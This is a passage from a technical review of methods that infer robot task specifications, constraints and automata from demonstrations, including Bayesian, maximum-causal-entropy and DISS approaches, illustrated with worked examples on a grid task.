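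Shah and colleagues estimate the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, as PolicyWalk does for rewards. They draw 10,000 formulas and discard the first 100. In a simulated test, an agent had to visit five places, three of them in a fixed order, and avoid five threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable. A run took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. They also tested TempLogIn, an earlier method that needs examples of failure as well as success. Limited to three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes, but its formulas captured none of the required behaviour. With five clauses, it was still running after 24 hours.

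### Setting the table

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) describes in most detail the main experiment with people, in which six participants set a dinner table. They gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces: two plates, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug. Motion-capture cameras tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The participants had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, put every required piece in its place, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order.

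With the prior that uses separate chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable, whichever subset of the demonstrations the method learned from. The tree prior added unintended rules. Even with all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon, a rule that only four demonstrations had broken. A method that rewards strictness can infer a requirement from a habit that most participants share. Shah and colleagues point out that such an extra rule limits the robot unnecessarily but doesn't make it set the table wrongly.

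This experiment is weaker evidence for the memory argument than it seems, because a reward may not need memory to enforce the order of the plates. If the pieces stay where people put them, anyone who puts the small plate down too early creates a moment when it is on the table and the large plate is not. A reward could penalise that arrangement. A poster by Shah and colleagues describes the requirements as not Markovian in the positions of the objects, but only the finished table hides which plate came first. The simulated test does require memory, since an agent's position doesn't show where it has been.

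The templates are a more serious limitation because they cannot express the drying rule, which applies again each time the robot gets wet, unless the designer adds a ready-made condition for it. A conference reviewer of *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* also objected that the test tasks were simple and did not match the paper's opening description of people who understand a task before they can perform it.

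The supervised version adds demonstrations that an expert has labelled as failures. A failure gives little evidence about how strict the task is, because most combinations of true and false clauses fail a formula. With three clauses, a success favours the formula by a factor of 8 over one with no preference, while a failure favours it by only $8/7$. Failures still help to reject formulas that would have accepted them. Shah and colleagues applied this version to simulated air-combat exercises with 18 friendly aircraft, in which a mission commander had judged whether each objective was achieved. Nobody knew the true specification, so the only available test was agreement with an expert, and they report that the learned formulas agreed well with the commander's judgments.

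### Inferring a task while it is under way

All of the methods so far learn from complete recordings. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (Yoon and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) presents a monitor meant to predict where a moving robot will go next, in time to prevent a collision. Extending the robot's recent path in a straight line often fails because the robot is about to turn towards something, so the monitor infers the robot's intent and predicts its movements from that.

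An intent is a formula of the form "reach all of these regions, in any order, and avoid all of those":

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{i}G\,\neg a_i\Big)\wedge\Big(\bigwedge_{j}F\,b_j\Big).$$

Yoon and Sankaranarayanan chose this class because a robot can reveal such an intent in a finite number of steps. No finite observation could confirm or refute an intent to visit a region infinitely often. The monitor produces the candidates by filling the gaps in patterns such as "reach ? while avoiding ?" with labels from the map. Five labels give 20 formulas of this kind. All candidates start with the same probability.

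The model of the robot is the exponential rule from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Let $\omega(x,c)$ be the cost of moving from cell $x$ to a neighbouring cell $c$, and let $C(c,\varphi)$ be the lowest cost of satisfying the formula from there. Then

$$P(c\mid x,\varphi)\ \propto\ e^{-\beta\,(\omega(x,c)+C(c,\varphi))}.$$

To find $C$, the monitor pairs the map with the formula's automaton and runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths.

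Suppose a robot can reach an airport in four moves by crossing a fire or in six by going around it, and its first move starts the detour. Each move costs 1 and $\beta=1$. If the task is only to reach the airport, the detour costs 6 and the direct route costs 4, so the first move has probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4})=0.12$. If the task is also to avoid the fire, the detour still costs 6, but starting toward the fire costs 8 because the robot would have to turn back, so the first move has probability 0.88. Starting from equal odds, this one move raises the probability of "reach the airport and avoid the fire" to 0.88. Like Chou and colleagues' method, the monitor treats a detour as evidence of a rule, but it doesn't need to know in advance how far from optimal the robot may be.

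After each move, the monitor uses the updated probabilities as the starting point for the next update. To predict future positions, it repeatedly samples an intent from these probabilities and simulates the robot's next moves. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan tested the monitor on simulated robots that followed paths from a standard motion planner and on recordings of people walking around a room. They report that its predictions were accurate and took a tiny fraction of the predicted period to compute.

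The formulas are the simplest in the four studies, and they can't require visiting one region before another. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan suggest that the changing probabilities can partly make up for this. A robot that has to visit the mug and then the coffee machine would first appear to want the mug and later the coffee machine, and this sequence of intents would hint at the larger task. This suits a monitor that has to predict the next few seconds, but a robot would need the ordering rule to carry out the task, and the monitor never produces one.

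## How was maximum entropy carried over to specifications?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues objected to learned rewards and proposed a method for learning specifications instead, which they posted in October 2017 and presented at NeurIPS in 2018. Like the Bayesian method of Shah and colleagues, it looks for the specification with the highest posterior probability, but it derives the likelihood from the dynamics and the principle of maximum entropy rather than from a count of clauses.

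### Comparing the demonstrator with random behaviour

They put a single feature into the 2008 path model: 1 if the path satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the demonstrator succeeds with probability $p$, and an agent who picks actions at random succeeds with probability $q$. All acceptable paths have the same reward, so the model scales their probabilities by the same factor, and it does the same for all unacceptable paths. The acceptable paths must have a total probability of $p$, which fixes both factors:

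$$\Pr(\xi\mid\varphi)=\Pr(\xi\mid\text{random actions})\times\begin{cases}p/q&\text{if }\xi\text{ satisfies }\varphi\\(1-p)/(1-q)&\text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The observer estimates $p$ from the share of demonstrations that satisfy the specification, and can find $q$ by simulating random behaviour or counting the acceptable paths exactly. Neither number requires solving a planning problem.

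For $N$ demonstrations, the log-likelihood compared with random behaviour is

$$N\Big[p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\Big].$$

The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. It is zero when the demonstrator succeeds as often as a random agent, and large when the demonstrator often succeeds at something a random agent rarely achieves. It has the same value for a specification and its negation, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude any specification that the demonstrator satisfies less often than a random agent.

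Suppose five demonstrations all obey two rules, and random actions break one rule half the time and the other 1 per cent of the time. The demonstrations are 32 times as likely if the task requires the easily broken rule as they are if it has no requirements, but only 1.05 times as likely if it requires the other rule. Shah and colleagues' likelihood would treat the two rules alike.

### Searching a pool of candidates

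Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a formula is quick, but computing $q$ is in general a hard counting problem, so the search is designed to compute it for as few candidates as possible. For example, "recharge and avoid lava" implies "recharge", so random actions can't satisfy the first formula more often than the second. If the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula scores at least as well, and the observer can skip the looser one.

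Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arrange all the candidates in a graph of such implications, from the impossible task to the task with no requirements. They start at the impossible task and work towards looser ones, computing $q$ only when a candidate accepts more demonstrations than every candidate directly before it.

Because the method prefers strict tasks, its result depends heavily on the pool of candidate tasks. If the pool contained every possible set of paths, the method would choose the set containing only the recorded paths.

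In their experiment, a robot already had the formula for recharging and avoiding lava, and a human operator gave five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. Each of the 930 candidates joined the known formula to one extra rule from a small grammar. Some of these rules were odd, such as one requiring the robot to be wet before it enters lava. The search computed $q$ for 172 candidates and took about 95 seconds, roughly 5.5 times faster than checking them all. The most probable extra rule was the drying rule.

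The combined formula still forbids lava on the map where the learned reward led the agent through it. But the experimenters designed the candidate pool to include the correct rule, so the test shows only that the likelihood can be used to pick that rule out of 930 candidates.

### When luck intervenes

The method inherits the 2008 model's error about luck. In the coin-and-prize problem, a demonstrator who wants only the prize always gambles and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so $p=0.1$. Random actions win the prize 5 per cent of the time, so $q=0.05$. The formula then gives the paths these probabilities:

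- gamble, then prize: 0.10
- gamble, then nothing: $0.45\times0.9/0.95=0.43$
- sure, then coin: $0.50\times0.9/0.95=0.47$

So the model predicts that somebody who wants only the prize takes the coin 47 per cent of the time. Anyone who did that would win the prize on about 5 per cent of attempts, not 10.

The inferred task can also be badly wrong. If the demonstrator gambles ten times and wins once, the likelihood of "end up with nothing" is about 76 times that of "get the prize". In this model a failed attempt can never count in favour of a task, because $p \ge q$ and so the factor $(1-p)/(1-q)$ is at most one.

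Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia point out a related fault in the grid task. The model discounts the possibility of slipping, so it doesn't predict that a robot will correct its course after a slip. They describe the model as suitable only for deterministic dynamics or for demonstrators who fix all their actions in advance. Deterministic dynamics involve no luck that could be misinterpreted, and a demonstrator with a fixed plan never reacts to events, so there are no reactions to predict wrongly. But the exception for fixed plans seems too broad, because the formula still fails in the coin-and-prize problem, where there is only one decision and every plan is therefore fixed in advance.

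### The causal version

In the version they presented in 2020, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia maximise causal entropy instead. The demonstrator receives a reward of 1 at the end of an acceptable path, 0 at the end of any other, and nothing along the way. Whether a path is acceptable may depend on all of it, so the soft Bellman equations now apply to whole histories. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, $\tau$ the length of a path, and $\theta$ the rationality coefficient. Then

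$$Q(h_t,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s_t,a)\,V(h_t,a,s'),$$

$$V(h_t)=\begin{cases}\theta\,\varphi(h_\tau)&\text{if }t=\tau\\[2pt]\log\sum_a e^{Q(h_t,a)}&\text{if }t<\tau.\end{cases}$$

As before, the policy is $e^{Q(h_t,a)-V(h_t)}$. One can draw the calculation as a tree in which the agent and the environment take turns. Where the agent moves, the value is the soft maximum of the branches, and where chance moves, it is their average. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two operations, but its equations have them the right way round.)

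The coefficient $\theta$ must make the model's success rate match the demonstrator's. A higher $\theta$ always means more success, so an observer can find the right value by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range where it could lie. For example, if a demonstrator succeeds 90 per cent of the time at the task "get the coin or the prize", an observer searching between 0 and 10 first tries 5, which gives a success rate of 99 per cent. That is too high, so the observer tries 2.5 (91 per cent), then 1.25 (78 per cent), and settles at about 2.3. A reward of 10 for success instead of 1 would only make the coefficient ten times smaller, so the scale of the reward no longer affects the answer.

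To see what a failed attempt reveals, suppose $\theta=5$ and the demonstrator gambles and gets nothing. Under "get the prize", "sure" has a value of 0 and "gamble" has a value of $0.1\times5=0.5$, so the demonstrator gambles with probability $e^{0.5}/(e^{0.5}+1)=0.62$. Under "get the coin or the prize", the value of "sure" rises to 5, and the probability of gambling falls to 0.01. The table compares the causal model with the 2018 one, using a coefficient of 5 in both:

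| Task | Probability of gambling (causal) | Probability of "gamble, nothing" (causal) | Probability of "gamble, nothing" (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the prize | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Get the coin or the prize | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| End up with nothing | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| No requirement | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the causal model, the losing gamble favours "get the prize" over "get the coin or the prize" by 57 to 1. It also slightly favours "get the prize" over having no task at all, whereas the 2018 model treats the loss as strong evidence against "get the prize". "End up with nothing" is still ahead, but only by a factor of 1.6, compared with 18 in the 2018 model. Seeing the demonstrator win wouldn't help, because only the choice counts as evidence. An observer needs a prior or demonstrations at other odds to reject the hypothesis that the demonstrator wants to lose.

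### Shrinking the tree of histories

The equations are easy to solve for one decision, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. A robot with four moves, each with up to two outcomes, has as many as $8^{10}$ possible histories after ten steps, or about a billion. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia noticed that most of the tree is redundant and shrink it with two rules:

- If every branch from a node leads to the same subtree, delete the node, because nothing that happens there matters.
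- If two nodes have identical subtrees below them, merge them.

A robot that touches lava at step 3 has failed whatever it does next, so a single end point replaces the roughly two million histories that could follow. If two routes bring the robot to the same tile at the same step, equally wet and equally charged, the same futures are possible from both, so their nodes merge.

Deleting a chance node doesn't change any values, since the average of equal numbers is that number. But the soft maximum of equal numbers is higher. With four actions of value $\alpha$ it is $\alpha+\log4$, so the algorithm adds $\log4$ for each of the agent's decisions it has deleted. Otherwise it would undervalue branches with many deleted decisions.

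The tree is written as a series of yes-or-no questions so that existing software can be used. Two questions identify one of four moves, and five fair coin tosses all landing heads represent a slip with probability 1/32. The soft maximum over four moves equals the soft maximum of two soft maxima, each over two moves, so splitting a choice into questions doesn't alter the policy. The questions must follow the order of events so that no action can depend on a later coin toss.

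The reduced structure is a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a yes-or-no function that engineers have used since the 1980s. The software builds it directly from smaller diagrams and never has to construct the full tree. If $c$ is the number of coin tosses per step and $S_\varphi$ is the set of states of an automaton for the task, then

$$\text{nodes}\ \le\ \tau\,(\log_2|A|+c)\cdot2^c\,|A|\,|S|\,|S_\varphi|.$$

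The limit grows in proportion to $\tau$, so doubling the time available doubles the limit, whereas it would square the size of the tree. The limit is also very loose. For the grid task with the five-state automaton, it is about 2.9 million nodes, while the actual diagram has 577.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia admit that linear growth is unsurprising in hindsight. Someone with the automaton could extend the 320 pairs of tile and automaton state with time steps and actions, which would take 12,800 entries. The diagram is still much smaller, and the software finds the merges automatically. The guarantee depends on the task needing a fixed amount of memory. For a task such as "repeat the first half of your path in the second half", the automaton grows exponentially with the length of the path.

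To score a demonstration, the observer follows it through the diagram. A recording contains moves and tiles but no coin tosses, so a standard logic solver first finds tosses that would have produced each recorded step. The observer then multiplies the probabilities of the actions along that path.

### Six demonstrations, one of them a failure

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the method on their grid with six unlabelled demonstrations of the full task. Five succeed. In the sixth, the robot keeps slipping left and runs out of time before it can dry off. Slips also made every demonstration that stayed out of the water less than optimal. For each of eight candidate tasks, they matched the coefficient to the share of demonstrations that satisfied it, then compared the likelihood with that of random actions:

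| Candidate task | Nodes in the diagram | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, avoid lava, don't recharge while wet (true task) | 577 | 27 |
| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 523 | 4 |
| No requirement | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |

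The true task ranks first despite the failure, and it makes the demonstrations about 160,000 times as likely as the runner-up does. Each diagram took two seconds or less to build.

The scores also show that an observer can't judge the parts of a task separately. "Avoid lava" has the worst score on its own, and adding it to "recharge" makes almost no difference, but adding it to the runner-up raises the log likelihood by 12. One likely reason for the poor score is that a robot that had only to avoid lava would keep well away from it, whereas one that also has to recharge must sometimes pass close by. A search that adds one rule at a time and keeps only those that improve the score could discard the lava rule too early.

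A second test used a single failed demonstration. The robot had 15 time steps and the same chance of slipping. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia assumed a success rate of 0.9, because the demonstration contained no success to match. The causal model made the path more than three times as likely under the true task as under "avoid lava", "recharge" or no requirement. The 2018 model gave relative log likelihoods of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true task, so it ranked the true task last and all three below random behaviour.

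When a demonstration fails every candidate task and $p$ is 0.9, the older model's factor is $0.1/(1-q)$, which is smallest for the task that is hardest to satisfy by accident. The older model therefore always ranks the least demanding of the failed tasks highest, whatever the demonstrator seemed to be attempting, whereas the causal model takes the attempt into account.

This is good evidence for making the entropy causal, although both tests use toy problems and a few candidate specifications that the experimenters chose. The method can only score specifications it is given, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia leave the choice of candidates and priors to later work.

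### Learning only what is forbidden

The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) falls between learning rewards and learning specifications. The observer already has a reward, such as "reach the goal quickly", and infers only a set of forbidden states, actions or features. For example, a particular road may have a speed limit that a general model of driving leaves out. Such a constraint is a simple specification that needs no memory, so it can express "never touch lava" but not the drying rule.

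They also start from the 2008 path model. If $C$ is the set of forbidden things,

$$\Pr(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\ \text{ if }\xi\text{ avoids }C,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise,}$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R}$ over the paths that remain. The reward and the demonstrations are fixed, so the only way to raise the likelihood is to make $Z(C)$ smaller. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

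In the example of the three roads to work, the model assigns probability 0.62 to the short road, 0.27 to the middle one and 0.12 to the long one. If no recorded trip uses the short road, assuming that it is closed makes each trip 2.6 times as likely. The same assumption about an unused long road makes each trip only 1.13 times as likely, because few drivers would have taken it anyway. A constraint explains why a demonstrator passed up an attractive option. Chou and colleagues reasoned similarly about detours, but here the probabilities also rank the possible constraints.

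Without further limits, the best explanation would forbid everything that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry instead add one constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the improvement falls below a threshold. Finding the best combination of constraints is hard, but this greedy method always removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best combination of the same size.

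They tested it on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward from earlier recordings of people crossing the empty room. The method detected the obstacle in the middle, but missed some of the squares it covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. This is one of the few tests in this line of work with real people. However, like the old model, the method handles random dynamics poorly, and a single person stepping on the obstacle would have ruled out a constraint there.

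McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, supplied the causal version of maximum entropy constraint inference. They describe constraints as a subclass of the specifications that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia infer. When moves can fail, even a careful agent may enter a forbidden state, so their constraints limit the probability of entering it. The observer sets each limit as low as the demonstrations allow, which depends on the largest risk the demonstrator chose to take, so the limits also indicate how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, the first five constraints the method added were correct and the sixth was not.

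Later work replaced lists of forbidden states with neural networks. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended Scobee and Sastry's formulation to continuous problems, using a network that estimates whether each action is allowed. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined such a network with causal entropy. As a test grid became more random, the method's reward fell slightly and its constraint violations rose slightly.

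*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why one might learn a constraint instead of a penalty. Suppose a short path through some state earns 10 and a path around it earns 9, but the demonstrator always goes around. A penalty of 1.5 for entering the state explains this as well as a ban does. If the path around later earns only 8, an agent with the penalty takes the short path, which earns $10-1.5=8.5$, while an agent with the ban still goes around. Learned rewards failed in the same way when the recharge tile disappeared. The survey also reports that researchers have tested these methods mostly in simulation, and that different constraints can still explain the same demonstrations.

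*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) still uses maximum entropy but no longer assumes that the observer knows the reward. The method used 20 unlabelled paths from two simulated experts, one who preferred grass and one who preferred rocks. It inferred both preferences and identified the water that neither expert could enter. It also marked several harmless tiles as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

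Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, object that many of these methods explore by trial and error and may break the constraints they are trying to learn. Their method learns the dynamics from the demonstrations and generates imaginary nearby paths that would have earned more reward. It treats these paths as evidence of what the demonstrator had to avoid, without a robot having to try them. It also applies the KKT conditions that Chou and colleagues had used to find the edges of regions. In simulated robot tasks, it learned safer behaviour from less data than the leading methods that work from recordings alone. It requires demonstrations that are at least locally optimal and never break the constraint, so unlike Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's method, it can't learn from a failed attempt.

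## How can an unlimited set of specifications be searched?

The causal likelihood can compare eight candidate tasks, but someone has to propose them first. Reward learners mostly avoid this problem, because once a designer has chosen the features, a gradient shows how to improve the weights. An automaton can't change by a small amount, because each transition leads either to one state or to another. There are also a great many automata. The table for the grid task has 20 entries, for five states and four colours. Each entry could be any of the five states, and each state could be accepting or not, so there are about 3 quadrillion ways to fill in the table. Many of them describe the same task, but a task can have any number of states.

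Earlier methods restricted the search to a pool of candidates or a few templates, or else mutated formulas at random and kept the better ones. (GRACE, which looks for reward programs, has no gradient to follow either.)

### Automata from labelled examples

In the neighbouring field of grammatical inference, the task is to find a small automaton that agrees with a set of sequences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For example, if "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow" are acceptable and "blue, yellow" is not, an automaton with one state can't fit the labels, because it accepts everything or nothing. Two states are enough. The start state, "dry", is accepting, and the other state, "wet", is rejecting. Blue leads from dry to wet, brown leads back, and yellow changes nothing.

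This automaton contains something like the drying rule, but it also accepts traces in which the robot never recharges, or recharges while wet and dries off afterwards. Infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of labels, and choosing the smallest doesn't guarantee finding the right one.

Finding the smallest automaton that fits the labels is also hard. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that deciding whether any automaton with a given number of states fits them is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly (cited in Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, 2022). Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that even approximating the smallest size is hard.

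In practice, SAT solvers, which are programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, can handle small cases. The three sequences above form a tree with six points, one for the start and one for each distinct beginning of a sequence. The solver assigns every point to a state. Points in the same state must not have conflicting labels, and reading the same colour from them must lead to the same state. The learner tries one state, then two, and so on until the solver finds a solution.

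### Guessing the missing labels

Demonstrations have no labels, and a demonstration of a task may fail at it or stop halfway. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues get around this by guessing labels for paths that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't. The search repeats these steps:

1. List the 20 smallest automata that agree with the labels guessed so far (at first there are none), and draw one at random, favouring small ones.
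2. Compute the maximum causal entropy policy for that automaton's task.
3. Compare the policy with the demonstrations and find a point where they do something surprising.
4. Draw a path from the policy that follows a demonstration up to that point and then leaves it. Choose a path whose label, if reversed, would make the demonstrations less surprising, and reverse it.
5. Draw a new automaton that agrees with the enlarged set of labels.
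6. Accept or reject the new automaton according to its energy, and go back to step 2.

The energy of a task $\varphi$ is

$$U(\varphi)=\text{size}(\varphi)+\kappa\,h(\varphi),\qquad h(\varphi)=-\sum_i\log\Pr(\xi_i\mid\pi_\varphi).$$

The size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton, which depends mostly on how many transitions change its state. The surprise $h$ is the negative log likelihood of the demonstrations, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. In Bayesian terms, the size supplies the prior. A task whose energy is 5 lower than another's is about 150 times as probable.

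Step 6 uses simulated annealing, which always accepts a better automaton and sometimes accepts a worse one, so that the search doesn't get stuck in a local minimum. If the energy rises by $\Delta$, the chance of acceptance is $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The temperature $T$ falls from 101 to 1 over 100 iterations, so the chance of accepting a rise of 10 is 91 per cent at the start, 40 per cent at iteration 90, and almost zero at the end. Every ten iterations, the search returns to one of the best sets of labels found so far.

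### A gradient after all

Steps 3 and 4 serve the same purpose as the gradient in reward learning. A demonstration's likelihood depends on the task only through the values of leaving the demonstration at each point, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call pivot values. Where the agent moves, the pivot value is the soft maximum over the actions it didn't take, and where chance moves, it is the average over the outcomes that didn't occur.

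The pivot values are ordinary numbers, so the surprise has a gradient with respect to them. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that an agent at point $i$ follows the demonstration as far as point $k$ and leaves it there. Then

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial v_k}=\sum_{(i,j)}n_{ij}\,\big(p_{ik}-p_{jk}\big),$$

where the sum covers the demonstrator's actions, each leading from a point $i$ to a point $j$, and $n_{ij}$ counts how often the action occurs in the demonstrations.

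Take the coin-and-prize problem, with a demonstrator who gambles and gets nothing. The current candidate is "get the coin or the prize", and the rationality coefficient is 5. Under this task the demonstrator should gamble only about 1 per cent of the time, so the demonstration is very surprising. Another path could leave it in three places:

| Place | Path that leaves there | Gradient | Change that reduces surprise |
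|---|---|---|---|
| At the choice | Sure, coin | 0.99 | Make this path unacceptable |
| When chance acts | Gamble, prize | −0.10 | None, since the path is already acceptable |
| At the end | Gamble, nothing | −0.89 | Make this path acceptable |

For the top row, an agent at the start has a 99 per cent chance of leaving by choosing "sure", and an agent who has already gambled has no chance of doing so, so the difference is 0.99. A positive gradient means the alternative should be worth less. Removing an acceptable path from the task always lowers the pivot value at the point where that path leaves the demonstration, and adding one always raises it.

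Making "sure, coin" unacceptable turns the candidate into "get the prize", which raises the probability of gambling from 0.01 to 0.62. Making "gamble, nothing" acceptable removes every requirement and raises it only to 0.50. DISS picks places with large gradients more often. (The printed pseudocode has the opposite sign here, and also in the acceptance and reset rules, but the text makes the intention clear.)

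In the water-and-drying example, suppose the current candidate is "recharge and avoid lava". The gradient is largest, and positive, at the point in the demonstration where the wet robot passes up the direct route to a recharge tile. The policy for the current candidate is quite likely to produce the direct route, so DISS draws that route and labels it unacceptable. The next automaton has to reject a path that goes from water to the recharge tile, and one of the simplest ways to do so is to require a visit to a drying tile in between.

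Unlike Chou and colleagues' search with counterexamples, DISS can reverse a bad guess, but it needs the available actions to differ from one another. Suppose two identical buttons both start the gamble, and the demonstrator presses the left one and wins. Because the demonstrator passed up the right button, DISS may label "right button, prize" unacceptable. An automaton that reads only outcomes must then reject the demonstration too. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as identical until some candidate task gives them different values.

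### Two experiments on one grid

Both experiments used the windy grid. In the incremental experiment, the learner started with two parts of the task, recharging and avoiding lava, and one unfinished demonstration, the one with the slip into the water. In the monolithic experiment, it started with no information about the task except two complete demonstrations, a finished version of that one and another that went directly to a recharge tile. The search allowed any automaton over the four colours. To favour automata that don't count steps, the team deleted blank tiles from the sequences and merged repeated colours.

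The experiments compared DISS with two baselines. One enumerated automata from the smallest upwards. The other was a version of DISS that chose at random where to relabel, but still used the sign of the gradient to decide which way to change a label.

DISS found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations in the incremental experiment. In the monolithic one, the energy dropped sharply at about 15 iterations, when the search discovered that touching lava is an irreversible failure. DISS reached lower energies than both baselines and found more good automata. The team also reported running times:

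| Method | Monolithic | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 s | 353 s |
| DISS with random places | 764 s | 464 s |
| Enumeration by size | 617 s | 820 s |

These are apparently times for whole runs, so they don't measure how quickly each method reached a good answer. Computing policies took most of the time, and DISS often returned to automata whose policies it had already computed. The team preferred to count iterations because a comparison in seconds would have favored DISS. The random baseline is more informative than the enumeration baseline, because it differs from DISS only in not using the size of the gradient. The enumeration baseline stands in for earlier methods, which searched different sets of formulas.

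Both of the best automata included the drying rule, but they differed from the true task in what they allowed after a visit to one of the coloured tiles. On this map, with 15 steps, the leftmost tile of that colour is effectively the end of the path, so the right and wrong automata lead to nearly the same behaviour, and some had exactly the same energy. Likewise, nobody can use a map without lava to learn that a task forbids it. Specifications have the same identification problem as rewards here, and a better search can't solve it.

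### Several small automata

Lauffer and colleagues look for a set of small automata that must all accept a path, and measure simplicity by their individual sizes rather than the size of a single automaton. In one example, two ordering rules that apply at the same time need either one automaton with nine states or two much smaller ones. The SAT conditions require every automaton to accept the acceptable examples and at least one to reject each unacceptable example. Two automata with three states each are neither simpler nor more complex than one with two and one with four, so the method returns every combination unless another is smaller on all sizes.

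Given ten labelled examples and ten minutes, the method could find up to 11 automata over two symbols or eight over four symbols. Inside DISS, on the same grid and demonstrations, it returned three automata that together matched the true task exactly. The search needed fewer than 60 guessed labels and took about as long as it did with single automata.

I think the choice of prior explains this success. The demonstrations and the causal entropy likelihood were unchanged, and the demonstrations still couldn't identify the true task on their own. But that task consists of separate rules, and the new measure of size favours such tasks. The method might do worse on a task without that structure. *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples* (2025) continues the work on labelled examples and looks for combinations of automata with fewer states.

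### Asking a language model

People can often describe most of a task in words. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) combine a written description with demonstrations. They first tried asking a language model to write the whole automaton, but the results looked almost random. They used Mixtral-8x7B, which is far weaker than the models of 2026, so this failure is poor evidence about current models. They got better results by asking it simple questions, such as whether visiting red and then blue is acceptable. The model reasons step by step, then must answer "yes", "no" or "unsure".

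To choose a question, the learner finds two small automata that agree with all the labels so far and picks a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects. Any definite answer eliminates one of them. DISS adds labels that it guesses from the demonstrations. In one recorded run, it correctly guessed that two sequences were acceptable, "yellow" and "blue, green, yellow" (the drying tiles are green here), and that seven were unacceptable, including "blue, yellow".

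The experiment used the familiar grid and two demonstrations. The description either contained all three rules or left out the drying rule. The learner could make up to 32 queries per iteration.

- With no questions, the method is plain DISS, and it never found an automaton with energy as low as the true one's before the runs ended.
- With more questions, the final energy tended to be lower. Many runs found exactly the right automaton, and others found one that was nearly impossible to distinguish from it on this map.
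- Even with all the rules in the description, the search needed 5 to 15 iterations of learning from the demonstrations.
- Leaving out the drying rule made little difference, because the demonstrations supplied it.
- Forbidding "unsure" made the results worse, since the model then invented answers.

The failure of plain DISS qualifies the 2021 results. Its search beat the baselines but wasn't reliable even on a small grid. The team also tried L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which works out each transition by querying sequences. It did no better than the other learner and often did worse, because more of its queries were about unimportant details, where a wrong answer could still add unnecessary states. The method still ranks the automata by causal entropy likelihood, so the language model helps propose tasks but isn't used to score how well they explain the demonstrations.

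### Reward machines

A reward machine is an automaton that gives a numerical reward with each transition. Like a specification, it has memory, but it can also represent degrees of success. For example, it can give a robot a reward of 1 for delivering weak coffee and 2 for strong coffee.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* searches for such machines by simulated annealing, but it changes table entries at random, without a gradient to guide the choice. Early proposals change about half the table, and later ones change only an entry or two. The likelihood uses the older exponential rule with $Q^*$ rather than causal entropy. On a version of the recharge task, a robot trained on the inferred machine matched the demonstrator's average reward of 1.0. When the task had two strengths of coffee, the robot averaged 2.0, against 1.37 for a deliberately noisy demonstrator,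 so it must have learned to bring the strong coffee. The robot performed well in both cases, but that doesn't establish that the inferred machines were correct. The method also needed 100 to 1,000 recorded runs and had to be given the number of states and the possible rewards in advance, whereas DISS worked from one or two demonstrations.

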